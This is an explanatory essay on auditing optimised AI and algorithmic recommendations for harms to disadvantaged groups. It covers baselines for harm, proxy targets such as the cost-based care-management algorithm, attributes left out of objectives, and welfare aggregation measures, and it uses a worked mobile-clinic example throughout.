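# Detecting harms to disadvantaged groups from optimised AI recommendations

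## What an optimised recommendation is, and what counts as harm to a group

An optimised recommendation is a decision or decision rule that a computer model selects because it scores best among the permitted options on a chosen quantity. Public bodies and companies use such recommendations to site clinics, rank people for housing and decide who gets a loan. The chosen quantity is usually a total or an average, such as visits delivered, years of life gained or money saved. A total can rise even when some people lose. If those people had the least to begin with, the recommendation has deepened a disadvantage, and the total does not show this. To find such losses, an auditor has to know how the recommendation was produced and decide what to compare it with.

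### The parts of an optimising system

Most of these systems work in two stages. A statistical model first predicts something about each person or place, such as how many people will live in a district next year. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best decision, then takes those predictions as given and sets the decision variables, the quantities the organisation controls. The objective is the quantity the optimiser makes as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a condition the decision must meet regardless of the effect on the objective, such as a budget or a legal minimum. The recommendation is the set of values the optimiser chooses for the decision variables.

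Osei (2026), in *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines*, formulates a general version as a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums. Person i has a predicted benefit ŷᵢ and receives a share zᵢ, between 0 and 1, of some resource. The optimiser maximises the sum of ŷᵢzᵢ while keeping the total of the shares within the budget, and a fairness constraint requires two groups to have the same average predicted benefit. The constraint can apply only to predictions because the true benefits become known only afterwards. When Osei ran this on US Census income data, the predicted incomes met the constraint, but the gap in true incomes was still about a third of what it was without the constraint (34.4% in California, 35.7% in Texas). In simulations, increasing the population from 500 to 8,000 people did not shrink the average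 gap.

Some models stop after the first stage. A model may score a patient's risk of sepsis, for example, and leave a nurse or a hospital rule to assign the bed. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress that scores affect people only through the decisions that follow, and that the same data can support two different rules. One rule ranks people by baseline risk, meaning how badly they would fare without help. The other ranks them by expected improvement, the difference between how they would fare with help and without it. American homelessness services have widely ranked people by risk, using a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT that scores how likely someone is to return to homelessness without extra housing support. Ranking by risk favours people in the greatest need, while ranking by improvement produces the largest total gain from a fixed budget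 but passes over people for whom the available help does little. An optimiser that maximises total benefit follows the second rule, whether or not anyone chose it. Raji and colleagues want organisations to make that choice openly, and say that if the help on offer does little for the worst-off, the help itself may need to change.

Ethiopia's health posts are a real case of prediction followed by allocation. In *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia*, Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) describe a planning tool they built with the country's Ministry of Health and Public Health Institute. The tool forecasts the population of each square kilometre, and its decision variables are which squares get an upgraded health post each year. The objective is the number of people within two hours' walk of a post. The constraints are the yearly budget and, if a region wants them, target shares of posts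 for each district. The researchers tested plans for three regions with and without the targets, and scored each district by dividing its share of new posts by its target share. Without the targets, the lowest score in each region was zero, meaning that at least one district that should have had posts got none. This happened in Afar even though it had 60 posts to place over five years and only about 30 districts.

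Planners often choose objectives of this type. *Optimization-based strategic planning for geographical healthcare accessibility in developing countries* (Davila-Pena, Scaparra and den Hertog, 2026) reviewed 56 studies. In 22 of them the objectives included some form of coverage, most often the number of people living within a set distance of care. Nine studies dealt with mobile facilities. One of these, a 2007 model for Senegal, uses coverage as its measure of equity. This is odd, because a head count rises fastest where people live close together. According to *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021), the classical models for deploying and routing mobile clinics have no equity objective or constraint. Only four of the 56 studies report that anyone carried out the plan, so most of this literature is evidence of what optimisers recommend, not of what happened to patients.

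### A clinic example

A small invented case has all the parts. A health service has 120 mobile-clinic days to divide between 900 town residents and 100 remote residents. It predicts that a day in town yields 90 units of benefit and a remote day 20. The law requires at least 10 remote days. With t for town days and r for remote days, the optimiser solves:

maximise 90t + 20r, subject to t + r ≤ 120 and r ≥ 10.

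Moving a day from the remote area to the town adds 70 units, so the optimiser keeps moving days until it reaches the legal minimum of r = 10. Without that minimum, it would continue to r = 0.

| Plan | Town days | Remote days | Units per town resident | Units per remote resident | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's plan | 100 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Recommendation | 110 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 10.1 |
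| Equal days per head | 108 | 12 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 9.96 |
| No service | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average rises from 9.4 to 10.1, but the remote residents lose half of what they had. The arithmetic is right and the plan is legal.

The objective adds up benefits across all residents, so it favours the town, which has nine times as many people, even though an extra clinic day would give each remote resident 0.2 units and each town resident only 0.1. The benefit people receive also matters more here than the number of clinic days. Remote residents now get 0.2 days per head against 0.11 in town, so the service seems to favour them if we count days, but they end up with less than half the benefit.

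### Harm compared with what?

The same 10 clinic days can be a loss or a gain for the remote residents, depending on the baseline, which is the situation that the recommendation is compared with. Each resident loses 2 units compared with today's plan and 0.4 units compared with equal days per head, but gains 2 units compared with no service at all.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give this dependence a formal shape. They define the harm of an action as the utility a person loses relative to a default action, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for that person. For a medicine the default might be a placebo, and for a negligent medical decision it might be standard clinical policy. They then prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. The clinic figures split in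 the same way, if everyone in a place receives that place's average:

| Baseline | Change per town resident | Change per remote resident | Total gained | Total lost | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's plan | +1 | −2 | 900 | 200 | +700 |
| Equal days per head | +0.2 | −0.4 | 180 | 40 | +140 |
| No service | +11 | +2 | 10,100 | 0 | +10,100 |

An optimiser that maximises the total uses only the net column, so it would give a plan that gained 700 units and took nothing from anyone the same score as the recommendation. The choice of baseline determines who counts as a loser, but it doesn't affect which plan has the highest total, because it subtracts the same amount from every plan.

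The choice of outcome also matters. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), whether an act counts as harm depends on the utility function as much as on the default. For example, whether a parent harms a child by refusing them ice cream may depend on whether the utility function reflects the parent's idea of the child's good or the child's own.

A public body usually measures harm against the present arrangement, which should mean what would happen if that arrangement continued. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, describes a patient whose disease is getting worse and whose treatment slows the decline. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, yet the treatment helped. A sound baseline therefore includes the same outside causes as the outcome it is compared with. Suppose a bridge closes next year and cuts the yield of a remote day from 20 units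 to 15. Continuing today's plan would then give each remote resident 3 units, and the recommendation would give 1.5, leaving them 1.5 units worse off. A comparison with the 4 units they received before the closure would put the loss at 2.5, wrongly including the effect of the closure. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, defines "business as usual" in this way, as the outcome expected if current arrangements continue and the proposal does not go ahead. Departments must keep that option on the shortlist as the benchmark for all the others.

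When the present arrangement is about to end anyway, the useful baseline is what the institution would do without the model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), following earlier work on housing vouchers, calls this the "bureaucratic counterfactual". This is often a hand-written list of priority categories or an official's discretion, and either may treat the worst-off better or worse than the model does.

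Even a realistic alternative can be a bad baseline. In another of Immerman's cases, a man chokes someone but holds himself back from doing something far worse. The victim is better off than if the man had not held back, but the choking is still plainly a harm. Similarly, a health service that had planned to close the remote clinics could present 10 days as a benefit. Immerman concludes that the baseline should be neutral, and he favours comparing an act with doing nothing to the person. That comparison suits strangers better than it suits a public service with a duty to treat everyone, because if doing nothing means sending no clinics, any plan with a single useful remote day harms nobody. Using the moral minimum as the baseline has a similar problem, because if the service is taken to owe only the legal floor of 10 days, providing 10 days counts as no loss.

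Philosophers disagree about what counts as harm. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the before-and-after comparison against the usual counterexamples and also discusses non-comparative accounts, on which being badly off is itself a harm. If 4 units is too little to live decently on, then on a non-comparative account today's plan already harms the remote residents, and "no worse than today" is a poor defence of a new plan. Alastair Norcross holds that an act can be better or worse for someone only relative to a named alternative. Eggleston replies in *Some Acts Really Harm* that we can also say simply that an act harms someone. An auditor can name the baseline in every claim of loss, as Norcross's view requires, without accepting that view.

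An audit usually needs more than one baseline. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models bank lending and defines "active harm" as a fall in a group's average credit score, and "relative harm" as the group doing worse than it would under the bank's profit-maximising policy. A group can improve and still suffer relative harm. For the clinics, the continuation of today's plan is the natural main baseline, because it shows who would lose something they now have. Equal days per head is a reasonable second one, because it does not depend on how the days are divided today. The auditor should fix both before seeing the results, since someone who chooses afterwards can usually find a baseline that shows no loss.

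### Protected groups, disadvantaged groups and the worst-off

A protected group is a legal category. Under the Green Book, for example, departments should show effects on people with the characteristics listed in the Equality Act 2010, such as age, disability, race and sex. Living far from a town is not on the list. If half the residents of each place are women, then women and men both average 10.1 units under the recommendation, so an audit by sex finds nothing wrong.

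A disadvantaged group is one whose members do worse on average, whether or not it is named in any law. The remote residents are such a group. The worst-off are the individuals with the lowest level of the outcome that matters for welfare, and they may be scattered across several groups. Suppose 50 of the town residents are housebound and get nothing from a clinic parked in the square. If the town average is still 11 units, the other 850 receive about 11.6 each. The worst-off people in the area then live in town, even though it is better served on average, and comparing town residents with remote residents would not identify them.

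Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, make this objection to audits that measure only differences between protected groups. In their example, a reform makes a decision rule pass a standard fairness test between two groups, but the variance of outcomes across everyone rises from 1.24 to 1.61. Protected groups still need separate attention, because discrimination is a distinct wrong and can affect people who are well off.

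A rule can also favour one group over another without using group membership as a criterion. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, used shelter figures from a large North American city to calculate what would happen if housing went to families before single adults. With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees would receive it, compared with 4.4% of everyone else, only because refugees were more common among the families.

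### What an audit compares

An audit compares what the same people would have under the recommendation and under the baseline. It has to use the outcome that matters to them, which may differ from the objective. In Kasy and Abebe's hiring example, the employer's model is optimised for productivity, while the applicants care about income. The same gap can also look larger or smaller depending on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio. Moon and Guha found a gap of about one percentage point, which is equivalent to a 26% better chance of a home for refugees. In the clinic example, the gap between town and remote residents grows by half, from 6 units to 9, while the ratio more than doubles, from 2.5 to 5.5.

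The auditor first chooses the outcome, the population and the baseline, then identifies the worst-off people and the subgroups to examine separately. The auditor then calculates who would receive what under each plan and estimates how that would change each person's outcome. The auditor reports the resulting levels, gains and losses side by side, with their uncertainty, and if the plan goes ahead, checks them against what happened.

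## How an optimiser harms people its objective leaves out

The clinic plan halves what remote residents receive, although nothing in the programme singles them out. A group can lose out this way because it is small, costs more to serve, is harder to predict, or has benefits that arrive late. It can also lose out because the objective measures its needs badly or omits something it depends on. These causes often occur together, but they leave different evidence and need different remedies.

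### A small group outweighed in the sum

In the clinic example, a day in town yields 90 units and a remote day yields 20, regardless of how many days each place already has. Every day moved to town therefore adds 70 units, so the optimiser keeps moving days until it reaches the legal minimum of 10 remote days.

An auditor can see this in the shadow prices that solvers for linear programmes usually report. A constraint's shadow price is the amount the objective would improve if the constraint were one unit looser. Here the legal minimum on remote days has a shadow price of 70, because the total would rise by 70 units for each remote day the law no longer required. When a group's service is exactly at a minimum with a positive shadow price, only that minimum protects the group. Without a minimum, service can fall to zero, as it did for some Ethiopian districts in the health-post plans that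 had no target shares.

A group can also lose when no constraint is tight. Suppose every town day after the hundredth yields 15 units less than the one before, so that the 101st yields 75 and the 105th only 15. The optimiser then stops at 104 town days and 16 remote days. The plan is well above the legal minimum, but each remote resident still gets 3.2 units instead of 4. The auditor therefore has to compare the plan with the baseline in this case too.

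### A proxy target that understates one group's needs

Organisations often cannot measure what they care about when they have to decide, so they optimise a measurable substitute, called a proxy target. Optimising the proxy harms a group if its members have lower proxy values than other people with the same level of need.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care management, a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at one hospital. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year in the United States. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the total cost of their care in the next year. The hospital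 automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Filling a fixed number of places with the highest-scoring patients maximises the total predicted cost of the people selected, even if nobody writes that down as an objective.

The researchers had scores, claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with equal scores.

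The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and low trust in the health system. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

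Two different tests produced the figures that people quote from this study:

| How patients above the 97th percentile were chosen | Black share |
| --- | --- |
| Original algorithm | 17.7% |
| Original algorithm, after simulated swaps | 46.5% |
| New model predicting total cost | 14.1% |
| New model predicting avoidable cost | 21.0% |
| New model predicting active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The rise from 17.7% to 46.5% comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the researchers tested that change separately, by training three new models on two-thirds of the data and testing them on the rest.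 Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions raised the Black share of selected patients from 14.1% to 26.7%. The selected patients' share of all active chronic conditions rose from 10.5% to 14.8%, and their share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%.

Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments but did little to correct the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

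An auditor can find this fault by comparing the health needs of patients from different groups who have the same score. The algorithm would have passed a check of predicted cost against actual cost. The comparison requires a separate measure of need, and *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, sets three requirements for one. The measure must not depend on the training target or on the data used to build that target, clinicians must be able to defend it as tracking need rather than use of services, and it must come from outside the model's own data pipeline. A count of chronic conditions may not meet these requirements, because patients have to see a doctor before they can be diagnosed. If so, the true gap in health could be larger than the study found.

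The 2019 figures describe the algorithm as it was several years earlier. Its maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A trial version that predicted a mix of health and cost cut the difference by 84%, to 7,758, and the maker and the researchers planned to develop it further. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that in the month the study came out, New York regulators told UnitedHealth, the company behind the algorithm, to show that it was sound or stop using it, and that UnitedHealth defended the product.

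Spending is still a common prediction target. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes how Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, predicts members' spending from historical claims when it adjusts payments for risk. A trade article, Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025), reports that AI models identified 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for older methods. A model does well on that measure by finding expensive patients, who may not be the sickest.

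Later research also changed the advice on how to build such models. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data and kept future cost as the target. One model used all 150 inputs, and another used only 128, excluding past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients.

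Adding inputs to a model can do harm because some inputs improve its predictions of the proxy but make its estimates of the real outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give an example from policing. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, then of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences. Yet adding neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrest raises that person's score. An auditor can look for such inputs in the documentation, but confirming the harm requires data on the real outcome or an assumption about it.

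In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) test the target before anyone builds the full model. Their method uses a small sample to estimate how much data a model needs to learn each group's pattern, then compares the groups. With 1,024 patients and total cost as the target, the estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. With chronic conditions as the target, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The test can warn of a problem using little data, but a target on which two groups look alike could still be a poor measure of need for both.

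### Attributes missing from the objective

A proxy is usually somewhat related to need, but an objective can also leave something out entirely. For example, a clinic might double-book patients who often miss appointments without considering how long they wait when they do come.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimiser whose objective leaves out some of what a person values. Each state of the world, s, has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so every state must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ. The optimiser receives a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and it keeps increasing that proxy.

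Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute ended above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the optimiser could use to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

In the clinic example, suppose nurses can also visit the town's 50 housebound residents, but the objective counts only patients seen at the clinic. The optimiser schedules no home visits, because each would take time that could go to clinic visits. Remote residents could get days back if a remote day came to yield more than 90 units, but housebound residents would get no visits however much they benefited from them, because the objective doesn't count that benefit.

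Losing an omitted attribute can still be worthwhile overall, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Choose any level of utility, however low. Optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person to that level or below if two conditions hold:

- For every utility level u, the set of states that are feasible and have utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute far enough makes the state either impossible or bad.
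- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage.

The theorem also implies that if the first condition fails, some incomplete objective does not guarantee such a loss. The first condition is met in the typical case where each further gain in an attribute adds less utility per unit of resources than the one before.

The paper's example is a content platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but optimise only the first two. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes they optimise. A short pilot could therefore record a real improvement just before the losses began.

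The result assumes that the attributes compete for resources, which is false when helping one group also helps another. For example, vaccinating some people can protect their unvaccinated neighbours. A legal or contractual minimum can also keep the loss small, and an organisation can stop the optimiser or revise the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true utility does, but somebody would first have to list the omitted attributes.

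The model also includes only one person's utility and leaves combining several people's preferences to future work. If we treat each group's welfare as an attribute, the first theorem predicts that an omitted group's welfare falls to its minimum. Whether this counts as an overall loss depends on how U weighs the groups, and a planner who cared only about total welfare might accept it.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a milder fault, in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. It models optimisation as selecting only cases whose proxy value exceeds a rising threshold. If the goal and the error follow normal distributions and the goal varies more, the average goal among the selected cases keeps rising, even though the proxy becomes almost useless for telling those cases apart. In another example, very large errors are fairly common and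 tend to occur where the goal is low, so the average goal among the selected cases falls towards its minimum. An auditor should therefore test a proxy among the people near the top of the ranking, since a good correlation across the whole population may not hold there.

An auditor can find omitted attributes by listing the services people receive now and checking which ones are missing from the objective and constraints. Records of these services may be incomplete, because an organisation that leaves home visits out of its objective may not count them either. Staff rotas and interviews can provide some of the missing information.

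### People who cost more to serve or are harder to predict

An optimiser can exclude a group because its members cost slightly more to serve, even when the group is as large and as needy as any other. Suppose every visit does equal good, but a visit costs £20 in one group and £21 in another, perhaps because the second group needs interpreters. An optimiser that maximises visits within a budget funds every useful visit in the first group before it funds any in the second. If that uses up the budget, the second group gets no visits because of a 5% difference in cost.

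The auditor can rerun the optimiser with equal unit costs. If the second group's share rises sharply, the group was excluded because of cost. This does not make the original plan wrong, because it does pay for more visits. But the cost difference may come from past neglect, such as a missing road or clinic, in which case the plan adds to an earlier disadvantage.

An optimiser can also harm a group whose needs it predicts poorly. The less informative a regression's inputs are, the closer its predictions stay to the average. Suppose two groups have the same average need of 4, and one person in each has a need of 10. If the inputs explain 80% of the variation in the first group, that group's person gets a prediction of about 8.8. If they explain only 30% in the second, the other person's prediction is about 5.8. A programme that takes everyone with a prediction above 8 accepts the first person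 and rejects the second, although their needs are equal.

A model can make such errors and still be right on average. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the synthetic version of Obermeyer's data. They grouped patients by the characteristics that predict illness, then compared predicted with actual illness in separate data. Overall, the cost-based score predicted 1.35 chronic conditions per patient-year, and the actual figure was 1.36. But it predicted too many conditions for the four healthier groups and 0.78 too few for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which made up a third of patient-years. For the 3% with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, it predicted 4.3 conditions when the actual figure was 7.7.

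The score disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. They were more likely to be in the under-predicted group, which held 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones. Within that group, the score also missed 0.61 more conditions for Black patients than for White patients. Better predictions for very sick patients would help with the first problem but might not fix the second. When Modenesi and colleagues trained a model on illness instead of cost, they found no detectable gap within any group, though a gap of 0.13 conditions remained overall. Part of the original error therefore came from using cost as a proxy for illness.

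More data can help when a group is hard for a model to learn. In a set of chest X-rays, Gulamali and colleagues used their method to decide which patients to collect more images from, and reduced gaps in accuracy by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. A lack of data can also prevent an audit. In an intensive-care dataset, Modenesi and colleagues could not compare errors for Hispanic and White patients because most of the Hispanic patients came from too few hospitals. An auditor should report such a group as untested, since we can learn very little about it from the absence of a detected error.

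### Benefits that arrive too late to count

Every objective covers some period, and benefits outside it count as zero. The care-management algorithm predicted only the next year's cost, so the prospect of a disease becoming serious in year three did not raise a patient's priority. The score that allocates donor livers in the United Kingdom excludes benefits after five years.

Suppose a clinic day in town yields 90 units of benefit at once, while a day of preventive care in the remote area yields 15 units a year for ten years. If the optimiser counts benefits over five years, the remote day yields only 75 units, so the optimiser chooses the town. Over seven years, the remote day yields 105 units, and the optimiser chooses the remote area instead. Heavy discounting, which reduces the value of later benefits by a fixed percentage each year, can also make the optimiser favour the town, without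 a visible cut-off.

The auditor can rerun the model with time horizons of different lengths and record each group's share. If a group's share keeps growing as the horizon lengthens, a short horizon disadvantages that group. This often affects younger people and those with slowly worsening diseases. A longer horizon disadvantages people with few years left, because they have less future benefit to count. It also relies on predictions for distant years, which are less reliable.

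### Reading an objective before collecting data

Many of these faults are visible in the written formulation of the optimisation problem. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that choosing the decision variables and constraints involves value judgements, as does choosing the objective. The auditor should therefore read all three.

The auditor can start by splitting each coefficient in the clinic objective, 90t + 20r, into the number of people and the benefit per person. This shows whether a place is favoured because its people gain more or only because there are more of them. The auditor should then check what must happen before a unit of benefit is recorded. If someone must attend, pay or receive a diagnosis, fewer units will be recorded for people with poor access than for others with the same need. The auditor should also check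 what each unit costs in each place, how much past data is behind each group's prediction, and when benefits stop being counted.

A cautious reader can assume that anything people value but the formula leaves out will fall to the lowest level the constraints allow, and ask whether that level would be acceptable. The same test applies to groups that the formula includes but whose interests are outweighed by other terms, since a minimum that officials meant as a safeguard can become the amount those groups get.

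An optimiser compares only the options its decision variables allow. The clinic programme can move days between two places, but it cannot select transport for remote residents or home visits for housebound ones, however much good they would do. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and why they accepted each proxy. The auditor can ask the same questions about options left out of the optimiser.

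The auditor should also ask how close to the best score a plan must be for the solver to accept it. Large problems often need approximate methods, and Laufer and colleagues warn that users may not know how far the result is from the optimum. In the clinic example, the plan with equal days per head achieves 98.6% of the best total. A solver that accepts any plan within 2% of the best could return either that plan or the one that leaves remote residents at the legal minimum. The auditor should therefore ask to see the near-best plans as well as the one the solver returned.

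## What totals and averages of welfare conceal

Even if an organisation corrected its objective to count all the relevant services, costs and years, it would still have to combine the results for different people into one score. Such a score is an aggregate welfare measure, which sums up how well a whole population fares. Each measure assigns every person a welfare weight, which is how much it counts one extra unit of benefit to them. A plain average gives everyone the same weight, and according to *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025), that is already a statement about how to distribute value.

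### Sums, willingness to pay and life-years

The utilitarian sum ranks plans by the total of everyone's welfare. With a fixed population, the average gives the same ranking, so both favour the clinic recommendation.

Maximising the sum favours the poor more than this suggests if the sum measures welfare itself. If a person's fourth clinic visit does more good than someone else's eleventh, a utilitarian who converts visits into welfare before adding them up will favour people with few visits. An analyst who adds up visits or pounds directly skips that conversion.

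Benefit-cost analysis usually adds up amounts of money, based on estimates of what each gainer would pay for a change and what each loser would need in compensation. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, proposed in 1939, the change passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. Suppose a town resident would pay £20 for one more unit of benefit and a poorer remote resident only £5. A plan that takes 3 units from remote residents to give the town 1 would then pass, because the £20 gain exceeds the £15 loss, even though total benefit falls by 2 units. Kasy and Abebe also define welfare through willingness to pay, but they multiply each person's amount by a welfare weight, which the ordinary test sets to 1 for everyone.

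Health services often count quality-adjusted life-years instead. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness or disability counts as some fraction, such as 0.6. This removes the effect of income but gives less weight to extending the lives of people with disabilities. If a drug gives two people ten more years each, one in full health and one with a permanent disability rated at 0.6, the first gain counts as 10 and the second as 6. The total is also the same whether one person gains ten years or 1,000 people gain about 3.65 days each.

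### An average that counts losses at the bottom more

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure that keeps the units of an average but falls when the same total becomes more unequal. His equally distributed equivalent is the level that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. For n people with levels y₁ to yₙ, it is:

[(y₁^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))

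The parameter ε sets the degree of inequality aversion. At ε = 0 the formula gives the plain average. At ε = 1 it would divide by zero, so the geometric mean is used instead. As ε grows without limit, the result approaches the level of the worst-off person. Each person's welfare weight is proportional to y^(−ε), so a person with half as much as another gets twice the weight at ε = 1 and four times the weight at ε = 2.

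At ε = 1 the measure compares proportional changes, expressed as differences in logarithms. Each of the 900 town residents goes from 10 units to 11, a gain of 0.095, for a total gain of 85.8. Each of the 100 remote residents goes from 4 to 2, a loss of 0.693, for a total loss of 69.3. The total gain is larger, so the equivalent rises from 9.12 to 9.28. At ε = 2 the losses outweigh the gains, and the equivalent falls from 8.70 to 7.59.

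| Measure | Today's plan | Recommendation | Equal days per head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average (ε = 0) | 9.4 | 10.1 | 9.96 |
| Equivalent, ε = 1 | 9.12 | 9.28 | 9.29 |
| Equivalent, ε = 1.4 | 8.97 | 8.71 | 8.86 |
| Equivalent, ε = 2 | 8.70 | 7.59 | 8.00 |
| Average of the worst-off quarter | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.44 |
| Minimum | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |

The recommendation is better than today's plan only when inequality aversion (ε) is below about 1.16. In an audit report, this threshold is more useful than a verdict at one chosen ε, because readers who would choose a different value can still use it.

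The formula gives an equivalent of zero whenever ε is 1 or more and anyone has a level of zero. In the variant where 50 housebound town residents get nothing from the clinic, both plans therefore score zero, regardless of what happens to the remote residents. Adding a small amount to every zero avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the amount.

### The minimum and the worst-off share

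Maximin ranks plans only by the level of the worst-off person. In the clinic example, the recommendation lowers that level from 4 to 2, so maximin ranks it below today's plan. If the housebound residents are included, the minimum is zero under both plans, so maximin ranks the plans equally. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, and then the next, until the levels differ. The 50 housebound residents have the same level under both plans, so the first difference is among the remote residents, and leximin ranks today's plan higher.

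A less extreme option is to average over a fixed share of the population, the worst-off. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) ranks policies by the average welfare of the worst-off share α, so that α = 100% gives the ordinary average and a very small α approaches the minimum. In an application that assigned people to a programme by education and previous earnings, the researchers estimated how the worst-off 25% would fare under policies designed for the worst-off 25%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 80% and 100%. An auditor can also score a policy at a given α if it was designed for some other purpose.

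For the clinics, the average of the worst-off falls for any share below 30%, stays level at exactly 30% and rises above that. The economist Anthony Shorrocks proved in 1983 that if one plan does at least as well as another at every share from the bottom up, every measure that rises with each person's level and never counts the better-off more will rank it at least as high. When each plan does better at some shares, as here, reasonable measures will disagree, and no further calculation on the same figures can settle which is right.

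None of these measures depends on who has which level of welfare. Suppose 50 people in one village get 2 units each and 50 in another get 6, and a new plan moves the clinic so that the two villages swap levels. The average, the equivalent at any ε and the minimum all stay the same, yet 50 people have lost 4 units each. The average for the worst-off quarter can even rise while people who were outside that quarter lose welfare and fall into it. An audit therefore has to compare the same people under both plans.

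### The argument for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of the utilitarian sum in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences between risky prospects, and society's ranking of them, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which roughly means weighing each outcome by its probability. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is too. He proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities, and treating people impartially makes the weights equal. Anyone who wants a different measure must give up one of the assumptions, and each looks reasonable.

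Harsanyi also offered a simpler argument, in which you choose a plan without knowing who you will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. In the clinic example, the recommendation would give you a 90% chance of getting 11 units instead of 10 and a 10% chance of getting 2 instead of 4. If the units measure utility, the recommendation is the better bet.

Peter Diamond rejected the theorem's assumption that society's ranking must follow expected utility theory. If two people are equally needy and a programme has one place left, the sum of utilities is the same whether an official gives the place to the first person or tosses a coin, yet the coin toss seems fairer. Amartya Sen objected to the theorem's interpretation, arguing that its utilities represent choices between gambles and that showing they measure welfare takes a further argument.

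The more immediate problem for an auditor is that Harsanyi's result supports adding up utilities, not clinic benefits, and utility may rise very slowly once a person has enough. Given the same 90% and 10% chances, someone whose utility from y units was −1/y would choose today's plan. Their choices would match an inequality aversion of 2, even though they have no special concern for the worst-off.

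### Arguments for giving priority to the worst-off

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), used a similar thought experiment and reached a different conclusion. His choosers do not know who they will be and have no basis for assigning probabilities. He argued that, because they could end up at the bottom for life, they would choose institutions that make the worst-off group as well off as possible. He also objected that adding up welfare lets one person's gain make up for another's loss, as if both were one person trading off parts of the same life.

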